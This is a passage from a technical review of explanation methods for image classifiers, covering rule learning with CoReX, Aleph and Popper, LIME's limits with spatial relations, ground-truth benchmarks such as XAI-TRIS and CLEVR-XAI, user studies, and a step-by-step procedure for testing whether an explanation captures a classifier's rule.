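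Faces are also an easy case for the method, which assumes that each image has exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes, all of roughly constant size. Rabold and colleagues add that the network may not use the chosen concepts, and suggest giving Aleph a much longer list of concepts, since ILP is good at discarding irrelevant facts.

Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar backgrounds. If a detector misses a part, Aleph treats the part as absent, because it treats any fact not on its list as false. Schwalbe and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds and tested detectors for more than 50 concepts in seven networks. The overlap for boats was 37.9% lower against machinery than against backgrounds of all kinds, and 10.9% lower in road scenes. Training the detectors with varied backgrounds reduced the problem but did not remove it.

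### CoReX: filters as concepts

CoReX, which Finzel and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each filter in the network's last convolutional layer as one concept. It uses concept relevance propagation to find where in the image each filter mattered, so no one has to outline parts.

The technique starts with the output for a class and passes it backwards through the network as "relevance". Each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

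R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ] × R_j

Here a_i is the output of neuron i and w_ij is the weight of its connection to neuron j. If a neuron with a relevance of 0.9 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 0.6 and 0.3. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a relevance map for the whole class. To get a map for one filter, CoReX blocks the relevance that flows through all the others.

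CoReX then keeps the filters whose relevance exceeds a threshold and draws a polygon around the area where each one mattered. It records the spatial relations between the polygons, including left and right, above and below, eight compass directions, closeness, overlap and containment. An ILP program, either Aleph or the newer Popper, learns rules from these facts. One such rule is that an image shows a teapot if it has a spout to the right of a handle.

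Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on the Picasso faces, photographs of people labelled female or male, images of 161 teapots and 170 vases, and microscope images of healthy and cancerous colon tissue. Fidelity is the share of images that the rules and the network classify the same way. The last two columns show the network's F1 score after the researchers switched off some of its filters. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

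| Images | Fidelity of Aleph's rules | F1 without irrelevant filters | F1 also without filters in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Picasso, test | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Female or male, training | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Female or male, test | 0.998 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapot or vase, training | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Colon tissue, training | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
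| Colon tissue, test | 0.998 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

(The rows for people use "female" as the class to explain. Rules for "male" had almost the same fidelity, but switching off their filters had less effect.)

### Which images the rules were scored on

The fidelity scores are less impressive than they look, because Finzel and colleagues apparently scored each set of rules on the images it was learned from. They learned one set from the training images and another from the test images, which were new to the network but not to Aleph. Since Aleph keeps the positive examples it can't cover, we should expect a nearly perfect score on its own examples.

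The Picasso rules show signs of overfitting. Rabold and colleagues covered nearly all the faces with one rule, while the broadest CoReX rule covered only 44 of the 257 training images. That CoReX rule classifies an image as a face if concept 357 is above concept 407.

Popper gives a more cautious picture. As Flügel and Mossakowski explain, it can look for the rules that minimise

cost = number of conditions + number of misclassified examples

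so an extra condition has to correct more than one mistake to be worth adding. With a limit of 30 minutes per run, Popper's fidelity on the Picasso faces was between 0.846 and 0.890. One of these results, 0.875, came from rules that used only three filters, which makes it arguably a better explanation than Aleph's 0.986 with 44 filters. On the other datasets Popper mostly reached at least 0.994, with one score of 0.885 for vases.

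### Switching off the filters in a rule

The masking test checks whether the network depends on the filters that the rules mention. On the Picasso training images, switching off 164 irrelevant filters left F1 at 0.992. Also switching off the 44 filters in the rules reduced it to 0.299, so the network depends on at least some of them.

The evidence that these 44 filters were special is weaker. Another 304 filters passed the relevance threshold, and switching off a random 44 of those would have been a useful control.

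The rules for teapots and vases matched the network's answers for 99.7% of the images, but the network did not need the filters named in the rules to classify the images correctly, since F1 stayed at 1.000 without them. Perhaps other filters compensated for the missing ones, as either screw can for the other under an OR rule, or perhaps the network hardly used the missing filters in the first place. The test would also miss a drop in confidence, because F1 changes only when an image's predicted class changes.

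Switching off filters, like removing the squares, can't test the relations in a rule. Suppose the rule is "spout right of handle" and the network fails without the spout filter. The network may need only the spout, regardless of which side of the handle it is on.

### Reading one prediction off a rule

A rule for a class can still help to explain a single image. CoReX takes the rule that covers the most images, compares it with the facts for this one, and reports which conditions fail. With the teapot rule, for example, three images might come out like this:

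| Image | Facts | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Teapot facing right | Handle, spout, spout right of handle | It is a teapot because the spout is right of the handle |
| Teapot facing left | Handle, spout, spout left of handle | The rule fails because the spout is on the other side |
| Vase with a handle | Handle | The rule fails because there is no spout |

The second image needs a different rule, because this one covers only teapots that face right.

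"There is no spout" can also mean that the spout's relevance was too low. The network correctly classified one photograph as a teapot, but the rules did not. The spout's relevance in that image was below the threshold, so the facts given to Aleph did not include it. A contrastive explanation would have reported the spout as missing, although it was visible in the photograph. Finzel and colleagues use such cases to find images that the network handles unusually, which is reasonable as long as users know that "missing" can mean "below the relevance threshold".

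Lowering the threshold would recover some missing parts but would also give the ILP program more facts to search. For the teapots and vases, 498 of the 512 filters already appeared in the facts, which allows about 247,000 rules of the form "one concept is above another". With only 331 images, some of these rules are likely to fit well by chance.

### Rules that fit without being the reason

One rule, about an artefact at the image border, covered a group of photographs that the network classified as female. When Finzel and colleagues prevented Aleph from using that concept, it found other rules that matched the network just as well on every image except one outlier. Because the network had not changed, at least two sets of rules fitted nearly the same outputs, and fidelity alone can't determine which of them, if either, describes how the network works.

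Another rule in the same test was that the eyes are above a smiling mouth. Eyes are above the mouth in every upright face, so the relation probably adds nothing and the smile distinguishes the classes. The rule suggests that the network associates smiling with women, but it doesn't show that the network uses the arrangement of the face.

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, try to avoid such mistakes by selecting a small set of internal features that is enough to reproduce a prediction. They then alter the image to check which visual patterns activate those features. On ImageNet photographs, they found that features often active for a class were not always among those selected. A filter can therefore be active in most images of a class, and so appear in a rule with high coverage, while contributing little to the predictions.

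The names in the rules are a further source of error, because CoReX only numbers its concepts. The teapot rule that covered the most images, 97 of 161, was "concept 27 is above concept 311". A person adds words such as "spout" after looking at the images in which a filter had the highest relevance. *LLEXICORP* (2025) gives this job to a language model, which receives the images and their heatmaps. The model can also describe how a concept relates to the class, for example that French fries count towards "cheeseburger" because the two often appear together.

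*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reverses the order by naming concepts before locating them. A language model proposes concept names for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat, and CLIP then finds the matching areas of the image. Every concept the method uses therefore has a name, but a cue that the language model does not propose, such as a watermark, may never get one.

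Vision transformers have largely replaced convolutional networks in many applications, but they are harder to interpret because they spread information across the whole network. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyViT, a method that replaces the transformer's final layer with a new one in which only a few concepts are active for each image. A rule learner then derives rules from those concepts. Strictly speaking, these rules explain the modified network, not the original.

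### Parts and relations from outside the network

The classifier can be a black box again if the facts come from outside the network. One source is a scene graph, which lists the objects in an image and the relations between them. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* uses images that already have such descriptions, records the classifier's answer for each, and searches for a query that retrieves exactly the images the classifier assigns to one class.

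The study includes a case with a known flaw. Its classifier sorted computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders into three classes. The first class was supposed to contain a large cube and a large cylinder, but the cubes in its training images were grey. The classifier assigned 125 of the test images to this class, and the search produced these results:

| Rule | Images in the class | Images in other classes |
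|---|---|---|
| Large grey cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 83 | 0 |
| Large grey cube, large cylinder | 93 | 0 |
| Large cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 108 | 547 |

The search found the first rule, and the researchers then removed one condition at a time. Without the metal object, the rule covered more of the class and still matched no images outside it. Without "grey", only about one in six of the images it matched belonged to the class. The researchers could tell from the rule, without access to the classifier's layers, that the classifier had learned the colour.

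A second test used 273 photographs that a scene classifier had labelled "desert road" or "desert sand", in nearly equal numbers. Oddly, 92% of the images with a road and some kind of equipment or vehicle were labelled "desert sand", while 72% of the images with an animal were labelled "desert road". The study suggests that mislabelled training images may be the cause. One of the most precise rules for "desert sand" included a relation (a motor vehicle along a road), but most of the best rules only listed objects. Heatmaps supported the findings, but making them required access to the network. Removing a giraffe from a photograph and querying the classifier again would have been a black-box alternative.

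Most images have no scene graph, but a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can describe them. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) use such a model to list the objects, properties and actions in a small set of labelled images. A search program then combines these into rules using AND, OR, NOT and counting, and picks the rule that classifies the most images correctly.

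When asked for the rule directly, five models scored between 46.1% and 50.0% on the same kind of drawn scenes, where guessing would score 50%. With the program search, they scored between 66.1% and 86.1%, but on one set of photographs the search made two of the five models worse. GPT-5 scored 65.0% after long reasoning and 68.3% with the search, which used about a twelfth as many tokens.

Their examples also show that a rule learner can be misled when it has too few images. For the concept "carrying a surfboard", one model given 20 images found the rule "someone is holding something", which fitted 96% of them. Given 100 images, it found a rule that included the surfboard. Other errors arose because the models' descriptions often left out the size of objects. One model reached 96% on the drawn scenes once the researchers had it query size explicitly.

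Wüst and colleagues explain labelled sets of images, not trained classifiers. An analyst could replace the labels with a classifier's outputs, but the researchers did not test this. They acknowledge that their method is weak on spatial relations because it does not track individual objects. *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026), which learns first-order rules from images without object labels, also leaves spatial information to future work. *ReCBM* (2026) uses "relations" to mean that concepts tend to occur together, imply each other or exclude each other. Such relations would not distinguish a proper face from a scrambled one.

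Measuring spatial relations is a safer way to get them. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) checks images against safety rules and uses a vision-language model only to select the relevant objects and relations. Object detectors, text recognition and depth estimates then locate the objects, and fixed geometric rules determine whether each relation holds. This produces a scene graph for each image, the kind of input Aleph requires.

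Scene graphs vary in size, so they do not fit an ordinary table. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of traffic scenes, gives each pair of objects its own row. One object in the pair is always the vehicle whose action needs explaining, and boosted trees predict which other object caused the action. This works for any number of objects, but a row for two objects cannot represent a condition on three, such as an eye above a nose above a mouth.

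Facts from a vision-language model may also be harder to check than facts from image segments. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) altered superpixels in medical images, recorded how the confidence in each concept changed, and fitted a local surrogate to the results. The surrogate's fidelity was generally lower, and varied more, for concepts from a vision-language model than for concepts based on segmentation.

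Experts can also write the rules themselves. To explain a single prediction, FLUENT, a method from Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues' *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), ranks a list of such rules by how well they account for the classifier's answer on that image. The rules can require several concepts together, allow alternatives or require that a concept is absent. The ranking allows for errors in the detected concepts and gives each rule a confidence relative to the others. That confidence can be high even if every rule is wrong, because FLUENT only compares the rules on the list.

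## Testing explanations against known rules and with people

Different rules can produce nearly the same outputs, so an explanation that matches a classifier's outputs may still describe the wrong rule. Researchers have therefore tested explanations on classifiers and datasets whose rules they already know. They have also measured what people can do with the explanations.

### Recovering the words a simple model uses

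Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive reviews of books and DVDs from negative ones. They limited each model to ten words per review, so they could read the correct words off the model. Each explanation method then named up to ten words and was scored on recall, the share of the model's words that it found. LIME's recall was above 90% for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing one word often left a tree's output unchanged.

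This test suits LIME in several ways. Recall doesn't penalise wrong words, so if a tree uses four words for a review, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones still scores 100%. The models also take single words as input, and single words are what LIME removes. With image networks, the superpixels that LIME removes don't match what the network uses in this way. Logistic regression is built on a weighted sum, like a LIME explanation. LIME also had 15,000 altered reviews for each explanation, 15 times the default for images.

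High recall shows that LIME found the words the classifier uses, but not how the classifier combines them. For example, a tree that requires both "not" and "bad" uses the same words as a tree that requires either one.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a reader who distrusts a random quarter of the words. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. The simulated reader had to use the explanations to identify the trustworthy predictions. Across eight combinations of classifier and dataset, the reader's F1 score was between 91.8% and 96.7% with LIME's explanations and below 15% with random lists of words.

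The simulated reader judged LIME and the random lists by different rules, though. With LIME, it removed the distrusted words from the surrogate and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. With a random list, it rejected the prediction if any distrusted word appeared. A list of ten random words contains at least one such word about 94% of the time, so the reader rejected nearly every prediction. The comparison with Parzen windows, a method that approximates the whole classifier and uses its gradient, is more informative. Parzen windows scored between 81.7% and 94.3%, and LIME did better in all eight cases.

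### Shapes that matter only in combination

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a harder test for images. They drew T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels and trained networks to classify the results. There are four versions of the task:

| Version | What determines the class |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right |
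| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they scale the background noise instead of being added to it |
| Rigid | A T or an L, anywhere and in any of four rotations |
| XOR | Whether the T and the L have the same sign (both brighten or both darken the picture) or opposite signs |

The XOR version uses the matching rule from the bracket example, with brightening and darkening in place of present and missing screws. Each version has 40,000 images for each of three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs.

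Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients. One of their measures is the share of the total attribution that falls on the correct pixels:

accuracy = attribution on the shapes / attribution on the whole picture

A map that puts 0.3 on the T, 0.3 on the L and 0.4 on the background scores 0.6. Another measure, the earth mover's distance, also accounts for how far the misplaced attribution is from the shapes.

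No method was best in every test. On the rigid and XOR images with smoothed noise, a simple edge detector that did not use the network beat nearly all of the methods. LIME often produced maps that made no sense, regardless of the network. Explanations could also differ greatly between two networks that classified equally well.

Even a perfect score would not show that a method had found the XOR rule. The correct answer for every XOR image is the location of both shapes, whatever their signs, and Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution before scoring it. A map that highlights the T and the L therefore gets a perfect score without showing that their signs have to match.

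### When the background helps the classifier

Smoothed noise is difficult partly because of suppressor variables, features that carry no information about the class by themselves but help a model remove noise from other features. For example, a network might use the background of a photograph to correct for the lighting on an object. Clark and colleagues count attribution to such a background as an error.

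Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with three inputs. The class depends on whether two hidden signals, s₁ and s₂, have the same sign, and d is noise:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The best classifier uses x₃ to cancel the noise:

f = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃)

The classifier's answer is the sign of f. For s₁ = 1, s₂ = 2 and d = 0.5, the inputs are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and f is 2. A linear approximation at this point has slopes of 2, 1 and −1, so it weights x₃ as heavily as x₂ in absolute terms. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the weight on x₃ a false positive because x₃ alone carries no information about the class.

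But the classifier does use x₃. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 while leaving the other inputs alone changes f to −1.75 and flips the predicted class. Whether x₃ belongs in the explanation therefore depends on what the user wants to know. A doctor looking for signs of a disease may want only features related to the disease, while an auditor needs to know everything that can change the output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) takes the auditor's view and counts any feature that influences the model as part of the explanation, even if the model should not be using it.

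Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, is designed to answer the doctor's question. It fits a local surrogate, then measures how strongly each feature varies with the surrogate's output across nearby training examples. In the example, the attributions become proportional to 2, 1 and 0.

On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods in the XOR and rigid versions, but edge detectors matched or beat it on the rigid images with smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings, which made their comparison fairer to LIME than the original one. However, they tuned the settings to bring the maps closer to the known answers, which an analyst with a real classifier doesn't have. PatternLocal also needs training data in which the same part of the picture means roughly the same thing across images, which is realistic for brain scans but not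 for holiday photographs.

The success of edge detectors points to another problem with these benchmarks. If the correct region stands out visually, a method can score well just by highlighting whatever stands out. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that artificial lesions in medical images may inflate scores in this way. Clark and colleagues also advise caution about their rigid images, whose shapes are unusually conspicuous. Any benchmark of this kind should therefore include an edge detector for comparison.

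### Questions about how objects are arranged

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) use computer-drawn scenes of three to ten objects. A network receives a scene and a question about it, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A program generated both the scene and the question, so it can also identify the objects the question is about. The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones that can involve comparisons, counting and spatial relations.

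The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. For the questions it got right, Arras and colleagues measured the share of the attribution that fell on the relevant objects. For complex questions, the scores below leave out counting and use the narrowest definition of "relevant", which includes only objects that the question has to single out:

| Method | Simple questions | Complex questions |
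|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.15 |

All five methods use the network's internals. Layer-wise relevance propagation is the backward pass that CoReX builds on, and Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from a late layer. Arras and colleagues did not test LIME.

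They chose each method's settings on the simple questions themselves, which probably makes the scores somewhat optimistic. The settings greatly affected the scores. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 when the starting image was the dataset's average colour but only 0.27 when it was black, so the replacement colour can affect this method as much as it affects LIME.

The researchers also checked their assumption that the network looks at the object in question. They used colour questions, which can only be answered from the object itself. The scores for these questions were similar, with relevance propagation at 0.87, which supports the assumption.

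Even on the complex questions, high scores only show that a map highlights the right locations. For the question "What colour is the ball left of the grey cube?", the relevant objects are the ball and the cube, so a map that highlights both is correct. The same map would be correct for a network that ignored the word "left" and picked the ball nearest to the cube. To distinguish this network from one that used the word, one would have to move the ball or add another one.

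### Logic gates and birds with missing parts

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) come closer to testing the rule itself. They built 21 small datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates and added inputs that have no effect on the class. They applied 14 attribution methods, including KernelSHAP, to networks trained on these data. An explanation fails if an input needed for the answer gets a lower score than one of the irrelevant inputs.

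Suppose an AND gate has two positive inputs with scores of 0.5 and 0.1, and an irrelevant input scores 0.2. The explanation fails because the gate needs both positive inputs, and one of them scores lower than the irrelevant input. With an OR gate, the same scores would pass, since one positive input is enough. Many methods had more trouble when every input was necessary, though the measure makes those cases harder. None captured all the necessary information in every setting.

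Schwenke and Atzmueller also test whether the scores are enough to reproduce the network's answers. They average the scores for each input value at each position, add up the averages that apply to a new input and predict the class with the highest total. This is a much stricter test than checking location. No sum of separate scores can reproduce XOR, so they also include a version with scores for pairs, and report that these help to distinguish the logical relations.

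Miró-Nicolau and colleagues test nine methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and LORE, on several kinds of data. For images, they use silhouettes of artificial birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The correct importance of a part is how much the network's output falls when that part is removed. The network was trained on both complete birds and birds with missing parts, so the altered pictures resemble its training data. Black is a natural replacement for a removed part because the silhouettes have a black background. The study reports significant limitations in current methods.

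But removing one part at a time misses parts that can replace each other. If either of two parts is enough for a class, this benchmark assigns both zero importance, so LIME's equal-mask weights of 1/2 would count as errors. Some poor scores may also be due to the settings. KernelSHAP had only 25 altered silhouettes for each explanation, which is too few to determine the weights if a picture has more than about 25 superpixels.

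A trained network may also fail to learn the rule its designers intended. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this risk by pairing artificial data with hand-built models, so the correct explanation follows from the model. Researchers could do the same for relations by writing one program that checks whether green is left of blue and another that checks only whether both are present. They could then score an explanation by whether it predicts the programs' different answers to the swapped picture. None of these benchmarks includes such a test.

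### What people learned from LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three studies with people. In the first, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had learned from newsgroup posts and relied partly on email headers and the names of frequent posters. The other had learned from a cleaned version of the same posts. Their accuracy was misleading:

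| Classifier | Newsgroup test posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who judged the classifiers by the test posts would have picked the wrong one. The workers saw explanations of six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each, and most of them picked the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method. They also did better when an algorithm chose documents whose explanations covered many different important words than when the documents were chosen at random.

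In the second study, workers improved the original classifier by deleting words they thought should not matter. Ten people each looked at ten explanations and marked words for removal. The researchers retrained a classifier for each person, showed each new classifier to five more people, and repeated this once more, ending with 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the new web pages rose, although the workers had never seen those pages and had no training in machine learning. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

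These two studies measured performance rather than opinion, and they are good evidence that LIME can be useful. Their tasks also suited what LIME does well. The workers only had to recognise that an email header is a bad reason to classify a text as atheist, which is true whether the header acts alone or in combination with other words.

The third study used the classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because of snow. The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them:

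| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 is large, but no control group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. All the students saw a bad classifier, so the drop in trust would be more convincing if another group had seen explanations of a good classifier and kept trusting it. As with the email headers, the location alone was enough to reveal the problem.

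### Predicting the classifier and liking the explanation

A more demanding test is whether people can predict what a classifier will do with a new input. In a study in the 2018 Anchors paper, participants who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour with higher precision and less effort than those who saw linear explanations or none. This is consistent with the form of an anchor, which includes the conditions under which it applies, whereas readers of a list of weights have to guess how far it generalises.

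*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that image attribution maps helped people in some of three realistic scenarios but did not help with ImageNet photographs. One possible reason is that a map can show that a network used an animal's ear but not whether the ear's pointed shape mattered. Another is that some explanations may be accurate but too complicated to understand. More accurate maps were not always more useful to people, so a good fidelity score cannot replace a study with users.

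Many other studies ask people which explanation they like. Participants rated DSEG-LIME's whole-object maps, LIMEcraft's hand-drawn parts and GenME's near misses, but nobody checked whether they could predict the classifiers' outputs better. Finzel and colleagues also evaluated CoReX with experts, and report that combining pictures with verbal rules was more useful for judging a network than either alone. Such opinions matter because people are unlikely to use explanations they find unhelpful, but a clear and convincing explanation can still lead someone to the wrong conclusion about a classifier.

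A test of performance for relations could use the two-square classifiers, which get the same LIME map. Participants could look at the map and predict the classifier's answer for the swapped picture, without knowing which classifier the map came from. Anyone who gives the same prediction for both classifiers will be right about one and wrong about the other, for a score of 50%. A group that saw the relational rule for each classifier could score 100%, though participants might still prefer the map.

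### A practical order for testing a classifier

An analyst who has a LIME map can find out whether it is enough by running four tests. This order starts with those that need the least editing of the picture:

| Test | If the result is | The explanation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on fresh masks | A close fit | Possibly only weights, as far as missing parts are concerned |
| | A poor fit | More than weights, or more queries |
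| Pairwise interactions | Clearly different from zero | Pair terms, an if-then rule or a small tree |
| Swaps and moves | A changed output | A condition on positions or relations |
| Attribute edits | A changed output | A condition on colour, size or another property |

An explanation that passes one test still needs the later ones, because a weighted sum can fit the classifier's outputs on every masked copy perfectly yet miss the effect of moving an object.

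**Fidelity on fresh masks.** In the picture with the green square in column 3 and the blue square in column 6 of the same row, the two squares get weights of about 1/2 each if red replaces the removed cells and all masks count equally. After 1,000 queries, R² on fresh masks should be about 0.65, slightly below the maximum of 0.67 for a weighted sum fitted to an AND rule. The map highlights the right cells, but the R² shows that separate weights are not enough to reproduce the rule.

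**Pairwise interactions.** The analyst now queries all 32 combinations of the five highest-ranked cells. The output is 1 for the eight combinations that keep both squares and 0 for the other 24. For the two squares, the interaction is

1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1

so the explanation needs at least the rule "both squares are present". Querying all the combinations is safer than removing only one or two parts at a time. If any one of three parts is enough for a class, removing two of them changes nothing, and their interaction appears to be zero as long as the third is there.

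**Swaps and moves.** Nothing so far separates "green left of blue" from "both squares are present". The analyst can now move the squares. Four new pictures are enough to separate five possible rules:

| Picture | Green left of blue | Both present | Green in left half | Same row, green on left | Exactly three columns apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squares swapped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
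| Both moved two columns right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue moved two rows down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue moved one column left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(Every rule in the table also requires both squares to be present.)

Each column has a different pattern of answers. If the classifier's answers match the first column, the explanation needs a relation, and LIME-Aleph can search for a suitable rule. Other rules can give the same five answers, though, so a match is not proof. For example, the classifier might require the blue square to be in the right half of the picture. Moving both squares two columns to the left of their original places would reveal this rule, because the blue square would then be in column 4 of the picture.

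With photographs, the analyst should also cut out the object, fill the gap and paste the object back where it was, to control for the effects of editing.

**Attribute edits.** The analyst has not yet changed the squares' colours, so the rule might apply to any two squares that stand out from the background. The analyst can turn the green square yellow, then restore it and turn the blue one yellow. If the output falls to 0 both times, both colours belong in the rule. If it falls only when the green square changes, the rule may be "a green square is left of another square". Testing shades between green and yellow would show roughly where the classifier stops treating the square as green. Changing the red background to grey tests whether the background as a whole matters.

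The last step is to test the finished rule on pictures that weren't used to find it. For the two squares, the analyst can pick 100 of the 4,032 possible placements at random and compare the rule's predictions with the classifier's. If all 100 match, the analyst can be 95% confident that the two differ on fewer than about 3% of all placements.
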